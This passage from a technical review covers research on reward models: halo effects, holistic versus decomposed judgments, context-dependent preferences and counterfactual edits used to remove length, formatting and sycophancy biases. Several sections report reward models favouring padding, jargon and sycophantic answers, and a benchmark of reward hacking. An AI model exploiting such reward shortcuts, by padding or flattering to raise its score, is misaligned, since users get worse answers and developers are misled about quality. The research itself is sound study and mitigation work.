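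All ten models Li and Chaturvedi tested did significantly worse on the mixed texts for at least some attributes. Telling the models to ignore the other attributes didn't reliably help. For three models, the average gap in correlation between the groups went from 0.183 to 0.186, from 0.161 to 0.163, and from 0.164 to 0.161. Removing irrelevant remarks from a model's written reasoning and asking it to score the text again worked better, reducing the gaps to 0.164, 0.142 and 0.139.

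These results depend on treating the human scores as correct. In support of the scores, Li and Chaturvedi note that the annotators agreed with one another about equally well in both groups. That makes it less likely that halo affected some annotators more than others, but their agreement would not reveal a halo effect that was the same for all of them.

### Experiments on decomposed judgment

Psychologists and decision analysts compared whole and decomposed judgments long before reward models existed. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Denniston and Gordon report an experiment with 151 people in which one group answered a problem directly and the other answered a version broken into parts. The second group made better judgments, especially on problems they knew little about.

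In another study, abstracted in Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013), 115 people evaluated their own jobs on two occasions. Calculating the overall evaluation from separate ratings increased agreement between people. But simple holistic evaluations were just as stable over time and matched supervisors' and job analysts' ratings just as well.

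The calculation may explain part of the extra agreement. If everyone's ratings go through the same formula, differences in annotators' priorities disappear from the result. That is useful when an organization has agreed on the priorities, but it can hide disagreement between annotators about how much brevity should matter.

*Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* supports decomposition more strongly. Participants answered the same questions twice, and evaluations built from attribute scores and weights had significantly less random error than holistic ones. The number of attributes made no significant difference.

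Random error can fall because mistakes in separate ratings partly cancel out. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for this in probability estimates. The simplest case is an average of n ratings whose errors all have standard deviation s and have correlation ρ with one another:

standard deviation of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

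Averaging four ratings halves the random error if their errors are unrelated. If the halo effect raises the correlation between errors to 0.5, averaging reduces the random error by only 21%, and if every rating repeats the same impression, averaging doesn't reduce it. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that affects all the ratings, such as annotators assuming that confident answers are accurate.

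*An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997) found that whether dividing up a judgment helped depended on the measure of success. It compared decomposed and holistic judgments by how well they agreed with each other, how stable they were over time and how well they matched an objective criterion.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had five annotators label the same video material in two ways. Raw agreement was 77.3% (alpha 0.494) when they gave single videos a pass or fail, and 54.7% (alpha 0.352) when they compared pairs of videos.

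The difference in raw agreement exaggerates the benefit. The reported kappas imply chance agreement of about 55% on the pass/fail task and 30% on the comparisons, which suggests that the comparisons allowed a third answer such as a tie. The chance-corrected advantage is still substantial. But the experiment also changed the format from comparing two videos to judging one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking about an attribute. Format can also lower agreement on narrow questions. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier video dataset with multi-level scores, where Fleiss's kappa was below 0.1 in one trial.

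### Checking an answer claim by claim

Developers can also break up the response instead of the question. An atomic judge model splits an answer into claims and checks each one, whereas a holistic judge model assesses the answer as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two on a task with known labels. The judge model was given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and classified the candidate as fully, partially or not at all supported by the reference. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as only partially supported.

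Zhang tried three main designs. The first split the candidate into claims and checked them against the reference. The second split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered them. The third, a holistic design, used a short rubric and told the model not to list claims. The table shows the accuracy of one judge model, GPT-4.1, on 400 answers from each dataset.

| Dataset and type of faulty answer | Split the candidate | Holistic | Split the reference |
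|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 97.75% | 96.75% | 97.25% |
| ASQA: half of a several-part answer missing | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% |
| QAMPARI: half of a list missing | 92.75% | 99.75% | 99.50% |

On ASQA, all four judge models tested were less accurate when they split the candidate answer into claims than when they used the holistic design, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. GPT-4.1 labeled only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. For example, an answer about a medicine can give correct dosages but no warning, and every claim in it will pass the check. A judge model is more likely to detect the missing warning if it starts from a list of what the answer should contain.

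Splitting the candidate answer worked better on misconceptions, where the fault is in something the answer states. It was at least as accurate as the holistic design for all four judge models, and the advantage was statistically significant for two.

Zhang built the labels mechanically. The fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference, and the incomplete ones contained half of the benchmark's answers, so an answer could count as incomplete without stating anything false. To check the labels, Zhang personally labeled 60 of the answers and disagreed with nine of the original labels. All nine were for ASQA answers that had been labeled incomplete but that Zhang considered fully supported. One gave the correct date for the Thirteenth Amendment's ratification but omitted the date it was passed, which the reference also included.

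Those nine changes reversed the ranking. For all three judge models in this check, splitting the candidate now beat the holistic design by one or two answers, and splitting the reference came last. With one annotator and 60 answers, these differences are too small to show which design is generally better. But the reversal shows that developers need to decide whether an omission counts as an error before they can tell which judge model is more accurate.

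## Stating the criterion before asking for a preference

Whether an omission counts as an error depends partly on who asked the question, which annotators often have to guess in a holistic comparison. Developers can instead state a context or criterion first, such as "the user is a pharmacist", and then ask which whole response is better. This makes the preference conditional, as in an all-else-equal preference, but doesn't hold everything else fixed, so the two responses can still differ in any number of ways. In a CP-net, the user's profession would be a parent of each attribute whose preferred value depends on it.

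### A patient and a pharmacist

Annotators can't tell from the request in the medicine example who is asking. Suppose two annotators compare W¬DL, a short answer with a warning, with WD¬L, a long answer that adds dosage detail. The first pictures a patient at home and chooses the short answer because it is easier to act on. The second pictures a pharmacist checking a prescription and chooses the long answer because it includes the dosage figures. They would have agreed if they had pictured the same user, but the dataset records only that they disagree.

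Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe such cases using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They suspect that most comparisons require non-basic judgments, and they cite studies in which two annotators agreed only about 65% of the time.

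Guessing at the context could alone produce that agreement rate. For example, annotators might always choose correctly for the user they pictured, but picture a patient 77% of the time and a pharmacist otherwise. Random mistakes could also produce it, so the agreement rate doesn't show how much stating the context would help.

Mixing contexts can also give the wrong ranking. Suppose 80% of users are patients, for whom the short answer is better by 1 point, and 20% are pharmacists, for whom the long answer is better by 5. On average, the long answer is better by 0.2 points. But if annotators picture users in the same proportions and follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the short answer about 59% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices will score it higher. The strength of the pharmacists' preference has little effect because each comparison records only which answer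 was chosen.

### Choosing a context, then judging within it

Pitis and colleagues divide the task into two steps. The first selects a context, and the second predicts which response is better in that context. Write c for the true context and g for the selected one. Let d(c) be the true difference between the two responses' rewards in context c, and e(c) the reward model's estimate of it. Then

|d(c) − e(g)| ≤ |d(c) − e(c)| + |e(c) − e(g)|.

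The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the true context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by selecting a different context.

Suppose the user is a pharmacist and the long answer is better for them by 5 points. The reward model would estimate 4 points for a pharmacist, but it treats the user as a patient and estimates that the short answer is better by 1.5. The total error is 6.5 points, of which 1 comes from the first term and 5.5 from the second. Even a model whose estimates were exact in both contexts would be wrong by 6 points if it treated the pharmacist as a patient.

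The bound also covers requests with several possible contexts. The first term then becomes an average over the contexts, weighted by their probabilities. The second term multiplies the error in each context's probability by the size of the estimated preference in that context, and sums the results.

This follows from the triangle inequality, so it doesn't prove that using two steps reduces the error, but it does help locate the error. If developers specify no context, all the error comes from predicting the preference. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is" followed by the full text of that response. Prediction would then be trivial, but selecting the context would be as hard as writing the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

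### Preferences that flip with the context

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each item has one request, two responses and two contexts. The response preferred under one context is rejected under the other, so a model that ignores the context can score only 50%.

One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and history, and the second covers economics. The context has two versions: a criterion that states what matters, such as verified nutritional facts, and a scenario that only implies it, such as a student needing the essay for a nutrition class.

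GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, responses and scenarios, then filtered out items that failed a list of requirements, leaving 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 comparisons with criteria and 100 with scenarios without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. They had deliberately made the choice easy for anyone who knew the context, so a high score is weak evidence of performance on subtler cases.

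Without a context, every model scored close to 50%. The table shows the accuracy of four models when they had one.

| Model | Given a criterion | Given a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model after training on the new data | 98.5% | 96.2% |

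These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the gain from training extended beyond the researchers' own dataset. The Mistral model improved from 67.9% to 78.7% on another team's context-dependent comparisons, which were not in its training data.

Selecting the criterion proved harder than using it. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4 guess the criterion for each from the request and the two responses. With these guesses, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the criterion after seeing which response the person had chosen. Developers can't expect to match that figure, because a criterion written afterwards can reveal which response the person chose.

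A person's earlier choices may be a more practical source of context. In a test with five invented users, whose choices GPT-4 Turbo supplied, the trained model scored 52.8% on average with no information about the user. The average rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, and to 76.2% with one inferred from 32. With the users' actual profiles, it was 80.3%.

### What newer models do

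Later tests are harder, and reward models still often fail to adjust to a stated need. For *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying qualities such as formality and technical detail. The models then rewrote the request to suit each response. For example, one version is a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

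The best of 24 reward models and judge models preferred the suitable response in 69.97% of pairs. The best score for picking it out of all four responses was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rankings also changed with the wording of the request. When the language model Qwen3-235B ranked all four responses at once, it gave the same order for three paraphrases of a request only 16.34% of the time, compared with 57.95% for the most accurate dedicated reward model. Zhou and Li tested only models with downloadable weights.

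Judge models also have trouble switching criteria on the same pair. In *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators compared responses to questions about images, one criterion at a time. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.718 on open-ended tasks and 0.805 on reasoning tasks. They preferred different responses under different criteria in 68.9% of the open-ended items and 86.5% of the reasoning items, although the researchers had mostly selected pairs with such conflicts. The best judge models matched the annotators on every criterion in only 32.78% of open-ended items and 53.17% of reasoning items. This measure is strict, because with just over three criteria per item, a judge that was right on each criterion 72% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on about a third of the items.

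A model's judgments can also depend on context without reflecting what the context implies. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave reward models examples of a user's earlier choices, then swapped the preferred and rejected labels. The swap seldom changed the models' predictions, even though other tests showed that the models were using the examples. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), judge models changed their verdicts about as much for irrelevant context as for relevant.

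*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models on pairs in which only one response met a particular user's needs. In the main test, the models had no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. These figures show how much a judge misses when nobody states the context, but they don't measure how well it follows a stated context. They may understate the loss, because human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general.

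### Criteria in annotators' own words

In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote their own criteria for requests involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three annotators then labeled each pair of responses under the given criterion, with ties allowed.

Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the instances because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, leaving 3,725 pairs. These conflicts show that people can disagree even when they have the same written criterion. For example, annotators given the criterion "suitable for a patient" must still decide how much detail a patient can use.

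The best existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched 66.54% of the remaining labels. Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model on 248,000 general comparisons and 69,000 comparisons with a stated criterion, and it reached 65.36%. Without the comparisons that stated a criterion, its accuracy fell to 58.67%. On text alone it fell from 75.30% to 54.92%, while on image generation it hardly changed. Having less training data may explain part of the drop.

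### Yes or no to a named principle

Binary Flexible Feedback replaces the comparison with a yes/no attribute judgment. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ask whether a single response satisfies a named principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability". They chose single responses because people who write reviews usually discuss one product at a time, and yes/no answers because people interpret the points on a rating scale differently.

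They took their principles from written feedback that annotators had given on 40,821 pairs of responses. A language model extracted each principle, decided whether the response satisfied it, and quoted the supporting passage. The researchers then kept a principle only if every other annotator's feedback on that response contained a similar one. This cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and a majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

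The filter removes idiosyncratic complaints, but it can also remove important ones. If only one of three annotators noticed that an answer about medicines lacked a warning, the filter would drop that observation from the training data.

The reward model learns to answer yes or no for each combination of request, response and principle. Its reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so a 90% probability of "yes" gives a reward of about 2.2. The table compares it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same requests and responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness.

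| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, with "accuracy of information" for every question | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes/no, with a principle chosen for each type of question | 83.6% | 76.3% |

In the last row, the researchers picked the principle that best described each part of the test. When they did not, the advantage over Bradley-Terry shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone choosing the right principle.

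Wang and colleagues also used the method to train a policy, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general assistance, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. The yes/no reward model in this experiment reasoned step by step before answering and the Bradley-Terry model did not, so the feedback format may not account for the whole difference.

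### What else differs within the pair

Naming a criterion such as "gives a safety warning" clarifies the question, but a reward model can still learn to reward length if the preferred answers are also longer. The risk is greatest when developers use the criterion to collect the preference but leave it out of the training data.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, try to filter out such pairs. A judge model scores each response twice, once on the criterion and once on overall quality without seeing the criterion. For each pair, they calculate

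attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the overall gap,

and discard pairs with a ratio below 0.6. Suppose two answers score 8 and 6 on the warning but 9 and 4 overall. The ratio is 2/5, or 0.4, so the pair is dropped because the overall gap is much larger than the difference in warnings.

An earlier filter keeps a request only if responses that satisfy the criterion have moderately higher overall scores than those that don't, to check that the criterion matters for that request. A policy trained on the fully filtered pairs scored 35.00% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, up from 25.67% before training. The score was 31.33% without the attribution filter and 28.67% without either filter. Each result comes from a single training run.

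The attribution ratio can still miss the problem it is meant to detect. A long answer with a warning and a short answer without one might score 9 and 3 on the criterion, and 8 and 5 overall. The ratio is then 1, its maximum, even if the judge model gave all three extra points for length. To rule that out, the two answers would have to match in everything except the warning.

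## Pairs of responses that differ in one attribute

Researchers edit text, usually with a language model, to create pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. They use the pairs to find out what affects a reward model's scores, to train the model, or to ask people what they prefer when everything else is equal.

### When length stands in for correctness

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers about medicines and always choose the correct one. In 90 of the pairs, the correct answer is the longer one. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer will match the annotators 90% of the time. Length and correctness are confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data, so a model can use one in place of the other.

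The ten exceptions may not be enough to correct the mistake, because correctness is harder to detect than length. Suppose the reward model can recognize the correct answer in 80% of pairs, whichever answer is longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, and the answer that looks correct an advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. Because the advantage for length is larger, the best-fitting reward model picks the longer answer in all 100 pairs, even when the shorter one looks correct. More pairs of the same kind would not change that.

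When two answers are equally correct but one is padded, this reward model scores the padded one 2.2 points higher. Its accuracy falls to 80% on pairs of equally long answers where only one gets the dosage right. A model that scored only length would perform at chance on those pairs.

Real datasets are less lopsided. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When only one response had a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures don't show that annotators liked lists or jargon, because the responses containing them may also have been better in other ways.

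### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute. They define the average treatment effect as

ATE = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)],

where x is a request, R is the reward, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute.

Comparing naturally occurring responses can give a very different estimate of an attribute's effect. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for correctness and nothing for length. In the same 100 pairs, the longer answers are correct 90% of the time and average 2.7 points, while the shorter ones are correct 10% of the time and average 0.3. Length has no effect on these scores, but comparing the averages would attribute the 2.4-point difference to it.

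A language model can instead rewrite each response with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. However, it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. A comparison between the original and the rewrite then counts the value of good spelling as part of the attribute's effect. Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the response again. To measure the effect of length on the score of a long answer, they would:

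1. Have the language model shorten the answer.
2. Have it lengthen the shortened version.
3. Subtract the reward for the shortened version from the reward for the lengthened one.

Both versions have now been through the language model, so any typos should be gone from both.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the reward. One misspelled review scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with a consonant, and the second began with a vowel again. Both rewrites had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. As the researchers misspelled more words, only the estimate from the two rewrites stayed close to zero.

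The method is guaranteed to work on average if the language model's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition, but edits to length may not. If the language model adds a warning whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes it whenever it shortens one, the two rewrites will also differ in the warning, and the estimated effect of length will include the effect of the warning.

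On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose designers had tried to remove another model's biases, including a bias toward length. The new model's improvement was smaller when measured with the double rewrite than with the simple comparison, and the model may have started to penalize complexity.

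An average can also hide the fact that an attribute's effect depends on what else is in the response. In the medicine example, dosage detail adds 3 points to an answer with a warning and subtracts 2 from an answer without one. If half the answers contain warnings, the average effect is +0.5, which is not the effect in either group. A developer would need to measure the two groups separately.

### Training on edited answers

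Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use edited responses as training data. Their method, Crome, separates causal attributes, which determine an answer's quality, from spurious ones, which only tend to accompany it. Factuality is usually causal in their scheme, and length and formatting are spurious. A language model lists the causal attributes for each question, and nobody has to list the spurious ones. Crome then adds two kinds of pairs to the original comparisons:

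- **Causal pairs** contain an answer and an edited version. The language model makes a good answer worse on one causal attribute or improves a weak answer on one. The label says that the better version wins.
- **Neutral pairs** contain two answers attached to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the label is a tie.

For example, the language model might delete the warning from an answer about medicines, and the label would mark the original as better. Crome could also pair a question about chess with a long and a short answer about medicines. A reward model that rewards length alone would score the long answer higher, and training would penalize the difference in scores.

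The training loss combines both kinds of pairs. With Δ for the difference between the two rewards in a pair,

loss = sum over preference pairs of [−log sigmoid(Δ)] + λ × sum over neutral pairs of [−½ log sigmoid(Δ) − ½ log sigmoid(−Δ)].

The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, applied to the original comparisons and the causal pairs. The penalty for a neutral pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 if the long answer scores 2 points higher. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

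The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving answers to other questions. It shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90% | 97.12% | 97.54% |
| Difficult chat | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
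| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
| Average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |

Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's across three underlying language models and two types of reward model. However, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of the six comparisons.

Another benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or presentation of test items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome was the most accurate method on 21 of 23 such changes. But its accuracy still fell by 19.78% in relative terms from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.54% for RRM.

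Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of several responses to each of 2,985 requests, and GPT-4 judged the selections. With four responses to choose from, Crome's selection beat the ordinary reward model's in 28.08% of cases and lost in 13.85%. With 32 responses, it won 44.79% and lost 21.88%. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won about 67% of the time in both cases, so its advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection.

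Every version of Crome trained with neutral pairs did better than the version trained with causal pairs alone. The version whose neutral pairs used unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The version that did best on reWordBench used neutral pairs in which the worse answer was rewritten to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

Attaching an unrelated question means nobody has to edit the answers. But a reward model could fit all the neutral pairs by giving every off-topic answer the same low score, and still reward length in relevant answers. The gains on reWordBench suggest that at least some of what the model learned carried over to relevant answers.

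### Using edits to test a reward model

Developers can also use edited answers only to find out which comparisons are teaching the reward model a shortcut. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the chosen response's formatting, length, tone or repetition, leave the rejected response alone, and check whether the reward model's preference changes. Write m for the chosen response's lead before an edit and m′ for its lead afterwards. Then

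sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits that make m′ negative),

where μ sets the extra penalty for reversing the preference. The comparison's weight in training is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose a reward model scores a chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and the lead shrinks to 0.6 after a program removes the chosen answer's headings. If this is the only edit, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. If the lead instead falls to −0.2, the weight drops to the minimum, because the reward model seems to have preferred the answer for its headings.

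Liu and colleagues recalculated the weights throughout training. The table shows the results on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Surface cues are poor guides to quality in the hard pairs. Guessing would score 50% on them, so the smaller model went from doing worse than chance, misled by those cues, to doing no better than chance.

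When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Adding the edited pairs to the training data lowered the average score over three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4. This does not necessarily conflict with Crome's result, because Crome changes the content that is supposed to decide the preference, whereas DynaCF changes only the presentation and keeps the original label.

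In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity", rather than choosing the attributes in advance. They test each reason in both directions. If the reason is correct, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's reward.

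Both edits had the predicted effect for 38% to 48% of the proposed reasons, depending on the reward model and the language model. GPT-4o's reasons passed this test 35% to 38% of the time, and attributes from a fixed list passed 19% to 23% of the time. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about 25% would pass. Even a plausible explanation of a reward model's preference therefore often fails this test and may be wrong.

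He and colleagues used the method to find six suspicious patterns, such as padding and overly assertive wording. They added these patterns to rejected responses and trained the reward models on the resulting pairs. On a benchmark of reward hacking, one model's score rose from 70.22% to 77.84%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.77%, so more than half of the gain could have come from additional training alone.

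### What else changes in an edit

These methods depend on edits that change the intended attribute and little else. He et al. had two judge models rate 50 edited response pairs on a scale from 1 to 10. Average scores were 9.19 to 9.60, compared with 1.82 to 4.21 for random edits. No people rated the edits, and one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written them.

Two published examples change more than the intended attribute. One edit was supposed to make a response ask which kind of wave the user meant, but it also deleted a stray question about whether there are water waves on the moon. The reward rose by about 2.5 points, and either change could have caused the increase. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names suitable activities and mentions cortisol, so a reader may prefer it for the information rather than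 the length.

A human check in a related field gave better results. For *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, one reviewer examined 100 edits that a language model had already accepted. Of these, 98 had removed the intended feature and 94 had preserved the correct label. But preserving a label such as "toxic" is easier than preserving everything that might affect a preference between two answers.

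Liu and colleagues edit responses with fixed rules instead of a language model, which avoids adding the model's style. An automatic check requires the edited text to share at least 55% of its words with the original, or more for mathematics and code, so an answer about medicines could lose its only warning and still pass. They acknowledge that some edits may remove useful information.

If a language model edits the responses, its style can become a shortcut too. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on edited responses, but GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected response in each new pair, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's style instead of the intended attribute. Crome reduces this risk by labeling the edited version as preferred when the language model has improved an answer and as rejected when it has made one worse. The double rewrite in *RATE* reduces it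 further by putting both versions through the language model.

Some attributes are hard to change alone, even with better editing. A more complete answer is usually longer. In the medicine example, adding dosage detail to a short answer with a warning (W¬DL) may also make it long (WD¬L). The annotator's statements don't determine which of these two answers is better. Crome would treat the pair as differing only in completeness and label the more complete answer as the winner, which puts dosage detail ahead of brevity.

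Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical analysis excludes this case by assuming that changing a causal attribute doesn't affect the spurious ones. They recognize that it often does in practice, which is one reason they use neutral pairs. When the long and short versions appear with an unrelated question, the tie label trains the reward model to give the extra length no value of its own. That helps if length is irrelevant, but the model doesn't learn from it that an annotator would give up some detail for brevity.

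Edits can also miss faults that nobody thought to test. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) compared edits to named attributes with a search guided by the reward model's scores. To find good responses that the reward model undervalues, they had a language model trained on people's preferences write a response, choosing likely next words that lowered the reward. The edits could find bad responses that scored too high but were poor at finding good responses that scored too low. The search found more of these undervalued responses.

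### Who decides which version is better

In Crome, a language model decides which attributes matter, and the edit determines the label, so no annotator compares the two versions. If the language model wrongly treats an attribute as causal, every pair built on that attribute will contain the same mistake. Crome's neutral pairs could also train the reward model to ignore length, even though the annotator in the medicine example prefers short answers when everything else is equal.

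Crome's filtering step may make such errors more common in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the edited pairs on which a reward model trained on the original comparisons is uncertain or disagrees with the label. This focuses training on pairs the model can learn more from, but the filter also keeps pairs where the label is wrong and the original reward model is right.

To collect human labels for single-attribute pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to create 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, choosing the response they preferred or calling a tie, and the majority judgment became the label. These labels are close to all-else-equal preferences, provided the edits changed little besides the target attribute.

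On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, which the reward models favored more than people did. It was 12.6% for structure, because people liked structured answers about as often as the reward models did. These rates somewhat overstate disagreement because they count a tie as a vote against the version with more of the attribute. Judge models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

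The same study shows the effect of deciding in advance whether an attribute is good or bad. To make new training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add one of the five attributes to a rejected response and kept the label favoring the original chosen response, so the training treated all five attributes as faults. After training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models favored structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so training against these attributes moved the models further from people's choices.

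Whether that is a failure depends on the aim. A developer may want less sycophancy than annotators choose, but for list formatting, the human labels are probably the better guide. Developers could find such conflicts before training by collecting a modest number of human judgments, though 100 pairs per attribute are too few to show how preferences vary with the request.

Another option is to let each user choose whether an attribute should increase or decrease. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) first trains a system to recognize attributes such as a simulated walker's step size and softness of movement. The user then watches the walker and asks for more or less of an attribute until satisfied, so nobody has to assume that smaller steps are always better. About ten rounds were enough, compared with hundreds of comparisons for standard preference learning,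 although the system had first learned the attributes from roughly 200 labeled clips. The experiments used simulated movement, where step size is easier to adjust independently than completeness is in a written answer.

### A bias that moves elsewhere

Even if a developer correctly identifies length as a fault, correcting the reward for it can make another fault worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting points for length. The language model's responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the shift.

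Single-attribute pairs can miss a bias that has moved to another attribute because they test the reward on responses that already exist. Training then produces new responses, which may combine attributes in ways that were rare in the test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it, even if the developer knows the true reward for every response in the set. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing the responses that policies produce after optimization and measuring several attributes at once, including ones the developer did not try to change.

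## Training models on attribute-level feedback

The most direct way to compare attribute-level labels with holistic comparisons is to train one policy on each and judge the responses they produce. If the policy trained on attribute-level labels does better, it may be because annotators gave more information about each response, which might have helped in any format, or because dividing the judgment into attributes helped in itself. Most experiments change both the amount of information and the format, but a few include comparisons that help separate their effects.

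### Marking errors where they occur

Later studies often start from an experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. A small language model, T5-large, answered questions using passages from Wikipedia. Annotators then read one answer to each question and marked three types of error. For each type, the table shows the unit of text that receives a reward and how often two annotators agreed.

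| Error | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

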